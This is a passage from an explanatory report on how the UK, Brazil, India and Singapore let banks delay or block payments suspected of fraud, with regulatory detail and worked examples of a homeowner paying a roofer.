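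Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power will not apply to them, which could suit a company that cannot risk a delay to its payroll. Consumers, charities and micro-enterprises (the smallest businesses) cannot opt out.

### When suspicion is reasonable

The regulation does not define "reasonable grounds to suspect". The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how British banks treat their customers, explained its view in *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (FG24/6). The guidance appeared on 22 November 2024, about three weeks after the power came into force. It sets out what the FCA expects, but it cannot change the regulations.

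According to the guidance, a suspicion needs "an objective factual foundation". Speculation is not enough, but the bank doesn't have to know that fraud has taken place. It should consider the circumstances of the individual payment, its own intelligence and the results of its fraud-detection technology. It should also calibrate that technology to limit the effect on legitimate payments.

An unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions. The FCA points out that even customers with steady habits sometimes make unusual payments, and that many others have good reasons for erratic habits. The EU's agreed text has a similar rule, but the British bank has time to question the customer. It can phone the Leeds homeowner on Friday and ask how she found the roofer. If she says that he repaired her neighbour's roof, the suspicion may disappear. If she says that a caller from "the bank's security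 team" told her to pay him, the bank has a factual basis for a hold.

The guidance does not specify how likely fraud must be to justify a hold. In the earlier invented example, only about one alert in fifteen at the middle threshold was a real fraud. A bank that automatically imposed a four-day hold after every alert would struggle to show that it had considered each payment individually. The Treasury's memorandum also rules out using the power against whole categories of transactions without specific grounds, so a bank could not automatically hold every first payment to a builder.

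The FCA's draft included a list of risk factors and types of fraud. Most respondents who commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They said it would go out of date and might lead banks to delay any payment that matched an item. Other respondents supported the list because they feared delays to legitimate payments. The FCA removed it and set out a general approach instead. That leaves banks free to respond to new frauds, but gives customers less to cite when they argue that a hold was unjustified.

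Firms also objected to the draft's use of a definition of suspicion from money-laundering guidance, because they worried that they would have to report every payment they held to the authorities. The FCA replied that a bank must assess its power to hold a payment separately from its duty to report suspected money laundering. Keeping the two separate also helps customers, because if banks had to report every held payment, the tipping-off rule could often prevent them from explaining the hold.

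A bank cannot use this power when it suspects its own customer of the fraud. If a criminal tries to transfer stolen money out of his account, his bank must follow money-laundering law instead. It can ask the National Crime Agency for a "defence against money laundering", which protects it from committing an offence if it makes the payment.

### What the customer must hear

The bank must tell the payer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from them to decide whether to make it. It must do this as soon as possible, and no later than the end of the business day after it received the order. For the Leeds homeowner, that is Monday evening. The bank must also form its suspicion by then, so if it finds its grounds late on Monday afternoon, it has only a few hours to write to her.

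The FCA expects the bank's notice to include the grounds for suspicion and to explain the risk clearly enough for the payer to understand it. The bank should explain this even if it isn't asking her for anything. A message that mentions only "routine security checks" would not meet this expectation. If data-protection law allowed it, the bank could explain much more by writing, "The account you are paying was opened last week, and other people have reported it."

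The duty to notify the customer does not apply "to the extent" that notice would be unlawful. The tipping-off rule is the main example. The wording suggests that a bank must still tell the customer whatever it lawfully can, so it may have to disclose the delay even if it cannot explain all its reasons.

Some respondents asked what a bank should do if it begins to suspect that the payer is part of the fraud. The FCA said the bank should not notify her. That makes sense for a real accomplice, but it denies a wrongly suspected customer the explanation she would need to correct the mistake. The bank may also need another legal basis for continuing the hold, because its power to hold the payment depends on fraud by someone other than the payer.

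Banks also have obligations under the Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules that require financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must build enough friction into payments to protect customers from foreseeable harm, without making it unreasonably hard for people to use their accounts. The FCA says that a bank will probably need staff who can answer questions in real time, by phone or in a branch. The bank should also tell the customer once it has decided whether to make the payment, unless the law prevents it.

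The regulation gives the roofer no right to hear about the hold from either bank. The draft guidance said the two banks "should share" information about delayed payments, but respondents pointed out that banks had no legal framework or common platform for doing so when a payment is first submitted. The final version only encourages banks to share the information, within data-protection law. Sharing it might spare the roofer a second investigation when the money reaches his bank.

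### If the bank is still unsure on the fourth day

Firms asked the FCA what to do if they still suspect fraud after four days but have found nothing to confirm it. The FCA replied that a hold does not change the terms on which a bank may refuse a payment. The bank must decide whether to make the payment by the end of the fourth business day, and must notify the customer by then if it refuses.

This reply leaves the contract to govern the hardest case, in which the homeowner has answered every question and read the warning but still insists on paying. Under *Philipp*, her bank must follow her instruction unless an express term or another law allows it to refuse. Having suspected fraud for four days does not give the bank any further right to refuse. If the contract has a broad fraud clause, the bank can refuse, although she could still argue that the facts did not fit the clause.

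Respondents noted that a victim who trusts the criminal may react to a refusal by paying from an account at another bank. They asked whether banks could use the hold to dissuade the victim as well as to gather information. The FCA confirmed that regulation 86 does not stop a bank from trying to deter a customer from paying by another route, during the hold or after a refusal.

### What the bank pays for a delay

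The FCA considers that while a payment is on hold, the money should stay in the customer's account and earn any interest the account pays, although the customer cannot spend it. Regulation 94A makes the bank liable for any charges and interest the customer has to pay because of the hold. The bank is liable even if its suspicion was reasonable, and even if it then refuses the payment.

The FCA illustrates the rule with an example from its older guidance on late payments. A customer pays her credit card bill from her current account, and her bank sends the money late. The bank must refund any charges and interest that the card company adds. Regulation 94A works the same way when a bank holds a payment, so it covers late-payment fees charged by third parties.

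The compensation a bank owes for a hold does not cover wider losses. Firms had asked whether they would have to compensate a customer who missed a profitable investment because of a hold. The Treasury's memorandum excludes this "loss of chance", and the FCA rewrote its draft after firms complained that the draft did not make the limit clear enough.

| Loss to the Leeds homeowner | Does regulation 94A cover it? |
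|---|---|
| A £12 late fee on her credit card | Yes |
| A late-payment charge that she owes the roofer under their contract | Yes, if the hold caused it directly |
| The profit she would have made on an investment | No |
| The extra cost of another roofer because the first took a different job | Probably not, since it is neither interest nor a charge for paying late |

The same limit matters to house buyers. The Global Treasurer reported unease in the property market, where a buyer may have to pay on a particular day. Interest that a buyer owes the seller for completing late looks like a cost the bank must refund, but the cost of a wasted removal van booking does not.

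These limits apply to holds that the regulation permits. If the bank never had reasonable grounds for the hold, it missed the ordinary deadline. The customer could then argue that the bank broke the strict duty described in *Philipp*, and claim her wider losses under ordinary contract law. She would have to prove those losses, and the bank could rely on any contract term that allowed the delay.

Regulation 94A probably has only a modest effect on how carefully banks use holds, although the Treasury expected it to encourage care. Suppose a hold costs the bank £10 in staff time and always prevents any fraud. British banks must now refund most victims of domestic APP fraud, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost, so missing a £4,000 fraud costs the sending bank about £2,000. The sending bank therefore saves money by holding any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being fraudulent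 (10 / 2,000). If it also had to refund a £12 late fee for every hold, that threshold would rise to 1.1% (22 / 2,000). The requirement of reasonable grounds therefore has to provide most of the protection for legitimate payments.

The government's estimates suggest that banks gain most from the power. The memorandum estimates a net benefit of £115.5 million over ten years, of which £96.6 million goes to payment firms, mainly because they will have fewer victims to refund. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services Amendment Regulations 2024* (2024), an official review of the government's impact assessment, rated the cost-benefit analysis satisfactory. The committee noted that the revised version included more on the risk of slowing legitimate payments, but thought the government could have discussed alternatives to the three extra days.

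### Payments started through another company

Some customers pay through a payment initiation firm, which starts a transfer from their bank account at their request. Online shops use these firms for "pay by bank" buttons. If the bank holds the payment, it does not have to tell the initiation firm.

Respondents warned that a customer could approve a payment and believe she had paid, while the shop received nothing, assumed she had cancelled and did not send the goods. The money might then arrive several days later. The initiation firm cannot cancel the order and may have to wait up to four days to learn what has happened. Some firms wanted banks to notify them at the same time as the customer, and some asked for an exemption from the power.

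Other respondents objected that extra notices would burden small banks during a short investigation and might tip off the customer. The FCA decided not to require notices but said it would consider the matter in its work on open banking, the system that gives outside firms access to bank accounts with the customer's consent. It could not exempt these payments through guidance and had no power to change the rules on cancellation. But it expects banks to treat an order from an initiation firm like any other unless they have objective reasons, backed by evidence, to treat it differently.

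### Holding money that has already arrived

The 2024 amendment gives the receiving bank no new power. Once the £4,000 reaches the York roofer's bank, regulation 89 requires that bank to make it available to him immediately.

The bank can rely on regulation 96(2), the force majeure provision, which excuses a firm from liability when other law prevents it from meeting its obligations. The FCA accepts this excuse when releasing the money would breach the main British laws on money laundering or terrorist financing. It also accepts the excuse when the employee responsible for reporting suspicions of these crimes cannot yet tell, for reasons outside the bank's control, whether releasing the money would be lawful. That employee might be waiting for documents from the recipient or an answer from the police.

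| | Outgoing payment | Incoming payment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulation 86 permits the hold | Regulation 96(2) excuses the bank from liability |
| Ground | Reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer | Release would be unlawful, or the bank cannot yet tell |
| Time limit | End of the fourth business day after receipt of the order | No fixed number of days; the FCA expects the bank to act as quickly as practicable |
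| Notice | A legal duty to notify the payer, with exceptions | The FCA expects the bank to communicate with the recipient, unless that would be unlawful |
| Charges and interest caused by the delay | The bank owes them under regulation 94A | Regulation 94A does not apply |

The roofer is therefore less protected than the homeowner. His bank could hold the money for more than four days, and if he misses a payment to his own supplier in the meantime, regulation 94A does not help him. When the bank does release the £4,000, the FCA says it should date the credit from when it received the money, so he loses no interest.

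The same payment could be subject to both kinds of hold. One respondent asked the FCA for a clearer framework for the combined delay. Others doubted that this would happen often, and the FCA did not change its guidance on this point. It did remove the phrase "high threshold" from its description of incoming holds, because firms might have read it as a new legal test.

The Consumer Duty still applies. A bank should track how many incoming payments it delays, how long the delays last, and how many of those payments it later releases. It should also have a process for unusual cases and probably staff the recipient can reach.

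### How often banks use the power, and what may change

The government expected the hold to affect only a very small percentage of the payments it covers. Ben Donaldson of UK Finance, the banks' trade association, told The Global Treasurer that banks would use the hold "fairly sparingly". It is hard to find published figures to check these predictions against.

Banks should have data on these holds, because the FCA tells them to record the grounds for each hold on an outgoing payment, how long it lasted, the value of the payment, whether they eventually made it, and whether the customer was vulnerable. During the consultation, some firms asked for compulsory reporting, and a few wanted the FCA to count false positives separately. The FCA chose to start with information from its ordinary supervision, possibly with some surveys, and to consult on a permanent reporting system later.

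Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, dealt mainly with the refund rules and covered payment holds only as background. Firms described more delays and freezes, but did not supply comparable figures on how often they held payments or how many of those payments were legitimate. One firm reported that it had held more payments after the refund rules began, but had since become faster at resolving them and now stopped fewer genuine ones. Without figures from other firms, we can't tell whether its experience is typical.

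The FCA has shown some concern about excessive controls. Its 2026 priorities for retail banks include a review of account freezes, according to *FCA retail banking regulatory priorities*, a summary by the law firm Browne Jacobson. Banks should make sure that their measures against financial crime are proportionate and do not cause customers unnecessary harm.

The legal basis for holds may also change. In July 2026, HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* proposed moving some payment rules from legislation into the FCA's rulebook and asked which should stay in legislation. The government expects to keep core definitions there and may keep important consumer rights there too. If the rules on holds moved, the FCA could propose a different time limit or different notice requirements without waiting for the Treasury to amend the regulations.

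The authorities' timetable, the *Payments Forward Plan* (2026), had scheduled the consultation for the second quarter of the year and the government's response for the fourth. The consultation came out two weeks late, on 14 July. Firms had until 6 October to respond, according to Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* (2026).

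## How does Brazil's Pix divide blocking between the sending and receiving banks?

In Brazil, a sending bank that suspects fraud can delay an instant payment for an hour at most, while the receiving bank can block the money for up to 72 hours, so much of the checking happens after the payment has settled. In Britain, the sending bank holds the statutory power to delay a payment.

### One institution writes the rules and runs the system

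Brazil's central bank writes the Pix rulebook and operates both the system that settles payments and the directory that links each Pix key, such as a phone number, to its owner's account. The directory also stores fraud markings, which record that a bank has found a user to be involved in fraud. Pix carried almost 80 billion payments in 2025 and had 926 participating institutions at year-end, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2025).

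Because of this double role, the central bank can build some blocking rules into the software. Since September 2025, the settlement system has automatically rejected payments above R$15,000 from certain higher-risk institutions, with some exemptions. Since October 2025, the directory has withheld the details of a Pix key if the recipient's bank has flagged the key or its owner for fraud. The payer then cannot start a payment to that key, even if her own bank would allow it.

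The central bank also requires every bank's contract with its customers to let the bank block money when it suspects fraud, and debit the money to return it without asking the customer each time. A customer who rejects these terms cannot open or keep an account. In Britain, by contrast, each bank writes its own terms on refusing payments.

### Two levels of suspicion

Suppose a homeowner in Recife orders a Pix of R$4,000 to a roofer in Olinda on a Tuesday afternoon. Each bank's response depends on whether it has a "suspicion" of fraud or a "well-founded suspicion" (*fundada suspeita*). Banco Central do Brasil's *26ª Reunião Plenária* (2025), a set of slides for the central bank's industry consultation forum, describes the scheme.

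| | Sending bank | Receiving bank |
|---|---|---|
| Well-founded suspicion | Must reject the payment | Must reject the payment |
| Suspicion | May wait before sending it: 30 minutes on business days from 8:00 to 20:00, 60 minutes at other times | Credits the money but blocks it for up to 72 hours |

On Tuesday afternoon, the homeowner's bank has half an hour, which is long enough to phone her and ask how she found the roofer. It probably isn't long enough to change the mind of a customer who has trusted a romance fraudster for months. If the bank learns nothing in that time that makes its suspicion well-founded, it has to send the payment.

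The slides say that a receiving bank "must" block the money on mere suspicion. Banco Central do Brasil's *Guia de implementação dos procedimentos de devolução no Pix*, a guide for banks last revised in October 2026, lets the receiving bank decide whether to block it. The difference could matter to a victim who argues that a bank should have blocked her money, but it may be small in practice because the guide also lets each bank decide what counts as suspicion.

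Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 142* (2021), as amended in September 2025, requires banks to reject payments to any account they have well-founded reasons to link to fraud. The duty covers Pix as well as older bank transfers, transfers within one bank and payment slips, and banks had to comply by 13 October 2025. Each bank chooses which factors to consider and may use public or private databases.

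The receiving bank must tell the account holder that it has applied this measure. Neither the EU's agreed text nor the British rules on outgoing holds give the recipient an equivalent right. The Brazilian right may not help the roofer if the homeowner's bank rejects the payment on its own suspicion, because his bank may not know about the rejection.

### The 72-hour block

The receiving bank's precautionary block (*bloqueio cautelar*) starts as soon as the money reaches the recipient's account. The roofer can see the R$4,000 but cannot spend it. His bank must notify him and then has up to 72 hours to investigate. The 72 hours include weekends, so a block that starts on Friday evening must end by Monday evening.

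If the bank concludes that the payment was fraudulent, it debits the roofer's account, returns the money to the homeowner and adds a fraud marking to the directory. It must tell the roofer about the debit. If it finds no fraud, it must release the money and tell him so.

The roofer can also end the wait by returning the full amount during the block. The homeowner can then pay him by another method, which may help if he urgently needs the money for materials. But he gives up money already in his account and has to trust her to pay again.

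The central bank introduced the block in November 2021 for individuals' accounts only, and in September 2025 extended it to all accounts, including companies'. By then, payments from individuals to businesses had grown to 43% of Pix payments, from 6% in 2020, so the original rule left out a large share of transactions. A fraudster could also avoid the block by registering a company. The extension prevents this but can delay honest traders' income.

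Receiving banks have only seconds to assess a payment, so Banco Central do Brasil recommends that they prepare in advance. It advises them to look up all their customers in the directory, for example once a month, and set their systems to automatically block incoming payments for anyone with many fraud markings. As a result, if several banks have wrongly marked the roofer, his current bank may block payments to him without any new evidence against him.

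### What happens after a victim complains

Since 2021, victims have also been able to use the Special Return Mechanism (*Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, or MED). It covers payments made by a thief and payments that the victim was tricked or forced into making. It does not cover payments sent to the wrong person by mistake or disputes over late or disappointing work.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
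|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The payer | 80 days from the payment |
| Opening the case in the directory | The payer's bank | Immediately; within 30 minutes in 95% of cases |
| Blocking the money | The recipient's bank | Immediately on notification |
| Deciding whether its customer committed fraud | The recipient's bank | 7 calendar days |
| Requesting the return | The payer's bank | 72 hours after the decisions are complete |
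| Returning the money | The recipient's bank | 6 hours in 99% of cases |

The payer's bank may not assess the complaint or ask for a police report before it opens the case. The recipient's bank must block the amount requested, or the entire balance if it is lower. It must also block incoming money while it investigates, up to the amount requested.

In the original version of MED, the search stopped at the first account, so a fraudster who moved the money on at once left nothing to return. The new version, often called MED 2.0, became optional in November 2025 and compulsory on 2 February 2026. Tracing beyond the first account was due to start on 11 May, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *28ª Reunião Plenária* (2026).

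An algorithm in the directory now maps where the money may have gone and notifies the bank that holds each suspect account. Each bank blocks the requested amount and assesses its own customer for fraud. The directory requests money only from users whose banks have confirmed fraud, and only if an unbroken chain of payments connects them to the victim's payment. If a bank clears its customer, the directory cancels the notifications further along that branch, unless another path still links them to the original payment.

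Suppose a criminal sends stolen money to a mule account, and the mule then pays the Olinda roofer R$4,000 for a real repair. The roofer's bank may receive a notification and have to block the money. He sold his work in good faith, so the bank should reject the notification and release the money, but it has seven days to do so. During that time the block takes priority over his direct debits, card bills and loan instalments, and only a court-ordered block ranks above it. Tracing money beyond the first account gives victims a better chance of getting it back, but it also brings more innocent recipients into the investigation.

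### What the official figures show

In October 2025, banks had to add a button to their apps so that individuals could file a complaint without speaking to anyone. Banco Central do Brasil's *27ª Reunião Plenária* (2025) compared the results with those from earlier months.

| | Monthly average, January to August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed payments | 1,309,143 | 3,401,579 |
| Complaints accepted | 338,620 (26%) | 297,681 (9%) |
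| Complaints rejected | 944,135 (72%) | 2,958,016 (87%) |
| Complaints cancelled | 26,388 (2%) | 145,882 (4%) |
| Disputed value | R$606.9 million | R$881.1 million |
| Value returned | R$56.0 million (9.2%) | R$62.9 million (7.1%) |

Complaints more than doubled, but banks accepted fewer in November than in an average month before the button existed. They accepted more in October, 422,243. Most of the additional complaints were apparently unfounded or outside the scheme.

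Banks could not recover 79% of the disputed value in November because the recipients' accounts lacked the money. Banks give that reason only after accepting a complaint, so the value figures probably leave out rejected complaints. The figures also predate tracing beyond the first account, so they cannot show whether the new version recovers more.

The rejected complaints give a rough idea of how often the scheme disturbs innocent recipients. In November, banks rejected about one complaint for every 2,250 payments, based on 2025's average of about 6.65 billion payments a month. Each complaint should have triggered an immediate block. Fewer innocent people lost access to money, because some accounts were empty and some rejections were probably wrong. Banks also reject a complaint when the recipient has already returned the money voluntarily.

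These false alarms come from customers, not from fraud models. The presentation does not include counts of precautionary blocks, payments that sending banks delayed, or payments that banks rejected on their own suspicion. Resolution 142 requires banks to keep daily records of fraud and attempted fraud, but does not require them to count the legitimate payments they stop.

The central bank has treated the rise in rejected complaints as a problem with the button. In March 2026 it asked selected banks how to make the process clearer and prevent misuse, and planned to introduce new rules in October.

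### How an innocent recipient can clear his name

A fraud marking can do much more damage than a 72-hour block. When a bank accepts a complaint against the roofer, or decides on its own that he committed fraud, the directory records the marking against his tax number and, where relevant, his Pix key. The bank must then reject all his Pix payments, incoming and outgoing, except returns. Since September 2025 this ban has covered all his accounts at that bank, not only the account involved. Other banks can see the marking and use it in their own risk models.

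If the roofer complains that his Pix payments no longer work, his bank should check for markings and cancel any it made by mistake. Banco Central do Brasil sets no deadline for this check in its guide. Only the bank that made a marking can cancel it directly, so if he has changed banks, he must go back to the old one. A marking that came from a complaint also disappears if the payer's bank decides there was no fraud and cancels the case.

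The bank that judged the roofer therefore also reviews that judgement. In December 2025, the central bank rejected an industry working group's proposal for a technical channel for *contraditório*, the right to answer an accusation. The central bank had earlier sent each bank a list of the markings that bank had made, in case it wanted to review them. The central bank also plans an automated clean-up of the directory. Both steps could remove old errors, but neither gives the roofer a chance to respond. Outside the scheme's own procedures, he can ask for a review of an automated decision under Brazilian data-protection law.

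### Who answers for a wrong return or block?

If the roofer's bank has already returned the money, he can challenge the return within 80 days. He must argue that the homeowner who paid him committed fraud, for example by falsely reporting a scam after he had repaired her roof. His bank may assess his argument before it opens a case, whereas her bank had to act on her complaint at once. The usual reason for speed, that a fraudster can empty an account in minutes, also applies to a dishonest payer who receives a refund.

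The challenge is poorly suited to honest mistakes. If the homeowner sincerely believed that he had cheated her and his bank wrongly agreed, nobody committed fraud. Her bank can still cancel the case and return the money to him. If it doesn't, he has to open a formal dispute with his own bank or go to court.

The guide allocates responsibility according to which bank made the wrong decision.

| What went wrong | Who is responsible |
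|---|---|
| The recipient's bank rejects a complaint about a real fraud | The recipient's bank |
| The recipient's bank confirms a real fraud, but the payer's bank cancels the case or never requests the money | The payer's bank |
| A dishonest payer obtains a return, and the recipient's bank will not open a challenge | The recipient's bank |
| A dishonest payer obtains a return, and the payer's bank wrongly rejects the challenge | The payer's bank |
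| The banks follow the rules, but the account is empty | Neither bank has to pay from its own money |
| A precautionary block delays a genuine payment | The guide assigns no responsibility |

As written, these rules give the recipient's bank a reason to side with the person who complains. The bank may owe the victim the money if it wrongly clears a fraudster, but the guide lists no comparable liability for wrongly ruling against an honest customer, unless the payer lied. Banks still rejected 87% of complaints in the November figures, which suggests that this incentive has not made them accept complaints indiscriminately.

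### Why the two standards still lack definitions

In October 2025, Banco Central do Brasil acknowledged in its slides that it had no objective criteria for either level of suspicion, so one bank may reject the homeowner's payment while another, with the same evidence, only delays it. If one alert in fifteen is a real fraud, as in the earlier invented example, a bank could reasonably call an alert a suspicion, but calling it a well-founded suspicion would be hard to justify.

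The missing definition also affects victims. A sending bank does not have to refund a victim from its own money if it followed the Pix rules on authorising and rejecting payments. Whether it followed them can depend on whether its suspicion was well-founded, which each bank currently decides for itself.

The central bank first listed the criteria as a priority for the last quarter of 2025. By March 2026 it was planning them for the second half of the year, and discussions with the industry were at an early stage. Jornal de Brasília (2026), in *BC destaca oito itens na agenda de segurança do Pix em relatório*, lists them among eight security items in the bank's management report. *BC planeja agenda de segurança do Pix com melhorias em bloqueio* (Shinohara, 2026) reports that they were still on the agenda at the forum's meeting on 26 November, along with improvements to the precautionary block.

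Precise criteria are hard to write, as Britain's FCA found when it dropped its list of risk factors. Brazil plans to set minimum criteria, which would leave banks free to consider other evidence.

From 1 January 2027, Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução BCB nº 584* (2026) will require a bank's assessment of well-founded suspicion to be compatible with the rules of the payment scheme concerned. Once the Pix criteria exist, banks will therefore have to follow them when they apply the general duty to reject Pix payments to suspect accounts.

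The central bank is also developing a fraud-probability indicator using machine learning. It plans to introduce the indicator in 2027, according to Bahia Notícias' *BC prevê regras contra mensagens ofensivas no Pix e indicador de fraude*. The central bank would calculate the probability for each payment in real time and share it with the banks to help them decide whether to authorise or reject the payment.

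The Hertha experiment suggested that signals from the whole payment system can improve detection, but a shared score can also spread a mistake. If the indicator wrongly rates the roofer as high risk, his customers' banks may all reject their payments to him, and changing banks may not help. The new criteria will need to specify whether a high score alone makes a suspicion well-founded.

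## What do India, Singapore, the Philippines and Australia require or propose?

A bank can also slow a payment without suspecting anyone of fraud. In April 2026 India's central bank proposed delaying most larger transfers between individuals by an hour, regardless of the risk the fraud model assigned them. By late November it had apparently dropped the idea. Singapore expects banks to stop payments that quickly empty a large account, which they can identify from the amounts and timing without judging the customer. The Philippines and Australia rely on banks' suspicions, and both protect banks that act on them in good faith.

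### An hour's wait for everyone

If a homeowner in India ordered an instant payment of ₹40,000 to a roofer, the first option in the Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper would have her bank provisionally debit her account and wait an hour before sending the money. She could cancel for any reason during that hour.

If the bank's fraud model flagged a payment as unusual, the bank would ask the customer to confirm it and tell her something about what it suspected. If she still wanted to pay, the bank would carry out the order. The paper does not say what should happen if she does not answer.

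The lag would apply when individuals, sole traders and partnerships send money to one another. It would cover existing recipients as well as new ones, so the homeowner's rent would be delayed every month too. She could avoid that by setting up a recurring payment, which would be exempt, as would cheques and all payments to merchants. She could also whitelist her landlord, which would exempt every later payment to him, or whitelist a single urgent transfer.

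Merchants would be exempt because banks and payment companies check businesses before letting them accept electronic payments, and because chargebacks are available afterwards. A roofer would be paid at once if he had signed up as a merchant, but would have to wait if he used his personal account.

The delay could apply at the payer's bank, the recipient's bank or both. The Reserve Bank preferred the payer's bank, mainly because a delay there would be easier to build. The payer is also the person the criminal is pressuring, and a victim who changes her mind could cancel without the other bank's help. A delay at the roofer's bank would work more like Brazil's precautionary block, except that nobody would need to suspect him.

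### The fraud figures behind the threshold

The lag would start at ₹10,000 per payment. The threshold is "exceeding" ₹10,000 in the paper's text but "₹10,000 and above" in its summary, so it is unclear whether a payment of exactly ₹10,000 would be delayed. The case for the lag rests on reports to India's National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal, where victims of online fraud can complain.

| Year | Digital payment frauds reported | Value | Average per report |
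|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | ₹5.5 billion | ₹21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | ₹22.9 billion | ₹33,000 |
| 2023 | 1,310,000 | ₹74.7 billion | ₹57,000 |
| 2024 | 2,400,000 | ₹228.5 billion | ₹95,000 |
| 2025 | 2,800,000 | ₹229.3 billion | ₹82,000 |

The averages are calculated from the other two columns. The Reserve Bank of India describes these frauds as rising. The number of reports is rising, but the total value hardly changed in 2025 after tripling in 2024. Some of the earlier growth may have come from more victims knowing about the portal.

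Payments above ₹10,000 make up about 45% of reported fraud cases and 98.5% of the money lost. If those shares hold for 2025, the average loss was about ₹179,000 above the threshold and about ₹2,200 below it. Exempting small payments therefore gives up almost no protection.

The same data suggest that ₹10,000 may be too low a threshold. For another of its options, the Reserve Bank calculated that payments above ₹50,000 accounted for nearly 92% of the money lost, so a threshold of ₹50,000 would still cover most of the losses. The paper does not estimate how many legitimate payments fall between ₹10,000 and ₹50,000, but the range includes many ordinary ones, such as rent, a tutor's fees or a roofer's bill.

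### What India decided after the consultation

Comments on the April paper closed on 8 May. The Reserve Bank published draft rules on 23 November 2026, and Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), citing other reports, said that the Reserve Bank had dropped the mandatory one-hour delay. Business Today's *A 'kill switch' for your bank account?* (2026) still listed delayed credit among the safeguards under consideration on 1 December, but its list matches the options in the April paper, so it probably describes that paper and not the draft. The fuller accounts of the draft do not mention a delay. The Reserve Bank seems to have left it out for now, although the draft is open for comment until 14 December and the final rules could differ.

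The draft would give customers more ways to stop their own payments. MK's *Banks must offer 'Stop Switch', trusted-person check to curb payment fraud* reports that customers could turn off individual payment channels, set limits per payment or per recipient, and choose hours when a channel stays closed. A "Stop Switch" would block all future payments the customer initiates, new payment mandates, and registration of the account on new apps for the Unified Payments Interface (UPI). Loan instalments, existing mandates and incoming payments would continue. Most of this would apply from 1 July 2027.

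The one-hour period remains in only one proposal, which would let customers name a trusted adult who must approve transfers above an amount they choose. Yadav, in *RBI Eyes ‘Stop Switch’ For Bank Accounts*, explains that this person would see the amount and the recipient but not the account balance, and that the payment would lapse if they didn't approve it within an hour. If the homeowner had named her brother and he was on a flight, the roofer would go unpaid. Under the April lag, by contrast, the payment would normally have gone through if the customer did nothing for an hour.

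In April the Reserve Bank considered making the mechanism compulsory for people aged 70 and over and people with disabilities, with a right to opt out. It admitted that someone with no legal interest in the account would then influence what its owner could do. The draft largely answers that objection by making the mechanism voluntary for everybody. The draft also exempts UPI, so the mechanism doesn't help customers when they pay people through a UPI app.

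Some fixed waiting periods remain, but they apply to account changes rather than individual payments, so they would affect each customer only a few times in the life of an account. Digital channels on a new account would start switched off, and the bank would cap transfers for the first 24 hours after a customer turned one on. Appointing or changing a trusted person would also take 24 hours. The EU's agreed text includes similar waits of four hours.

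From 1 January 2027, the draft would also widen what counts as negligence by a bank in cases of unauthorised payments. The Business Standard editorial *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) lists failures to send alerts, respond promptly to complaints and apply the controls a customer has chosen. The list does not include blocking a legitimate payment by mistake.

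### India's move towards suspicion

While the uniform delay was fading, two other developments pointed towards holds based on suspicion. The Business Standard editorial reports that India's Supreme Court, in a case about "digital arrest", pushed for banks to spot payments that do not fit a customer's past behaviour and suspend them temporarily. In this scam, criminals pose as officials and frighten the victim into paying. Victims reported more than 21,900 cases between January and August 2026, with losses of over ₹6.47 billion, or roughly ₹295,000 each. A criminal who can keep someone frightened on a video call can probably also wait out a one-hour delay, so these cases support having banks question customers about suspicious payments more than they support the delay.

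The Court's test is a crude one, though, since the Pune homeowner's first payment to a roofer would also fail it.

In September the Reserve Bank also proposed temporary holds on money received in suspected mule accounts, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes temporary debit holds on suspected money mule accounts* (2026). Banks could immediately hold the amounts linked to a fraud, and the customer would have 20 days to explain the transactions. Holding only the linked amount is much kinder than freezing the whole account. If ₹40,000 of the roofer's balance came from a suspected fraud, he could still spend the rest. But the 20 days is only his deadline to respond, so if he answered on the first day, he would still have little idea how soon he would get the money.

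The April paper also suggested limiting how much money an account could receive, whether or not the bank suspected fraud. The limit would be ₹2.5 million a year, or less if the bank chose, unless the customer had shown a need for more. Anything above it would arrive as a "shadow credit", which the customer could see but not spend until they satisfied the bank that the payment was genuine. If they could not do so within about 30 days, the bank would send the money back.

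A roofer who charges ₹40,000 a job would reach that limit with his 63rd job of the year. If he kept poor records, the customer would get her money back even though he had done the work, and he would have to pursue her for payment. The Reserve Bank of India recognised that extra requests for documents could inconvenience customers, and it wanted banks to lift the limit for those who could show a suitable income or turnover. This would exempt most established businesses, but not a roofer in his first good year.

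### Singapore's rule for accounts that empty fast

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, sets out duties for banks and telephone companies in certain phishing scams. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (the central bank) and the telecoms regulator issued it as guidelines. A duty to watch for fraud in real time followed six months later.

That duty applies to accounts holding at least S$50,000. If the bank suspects phishing, it should stop the payment that would bring the total leaving the account within 24 hours to more than half the balance. It can then block the payment until the customer confirms it, or notify the customer and hold or block the payment for at least 24 hours. The framework sets no maximum period.

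A homeowner in Singapore with S$60,000 in her account might pay a roofer S$20,000 in the morning and a scaffolding firm S$12,000 in the afternoon. The second payment brings the total to more than half her balance, although it is smaller than the first and may be more ordinary. But she can work out in advance that it might be blocked, and warn her bank or spread the payments over two days, which she couldn't do if the decision depended on a model whose inputs were secret.

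The Singaporean test is also harder to evade than the Indian threshold because it adds up the whole day's payments. The Indian threshold applied to each payment separately, so a criminal could have avoided the lag by having the victim send ₹179,000 in 18 payments of just under ₹10,000.

The S$50,000 floor is harder to defend from the victim's point of view, because someone with life savings of S$45,000 can lose all of it without triggering this rule. But the floor also keeps the rule from applying to the many people whose accounts nearly empty every month when they pay their rent and card bills.

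A bank that fails in its duties must bear the phishing victim's loss. If the bank meets its duties but a telephone company fails in its own, the loss may pass to the telephone company. Otherwise, the victim bears it. The framework does not cover people who were tricked into authorising the payment themselves. It also does not give a bank immunity for delaying an honest customer's payment, and it could not, because guidelines cannot override contract law.

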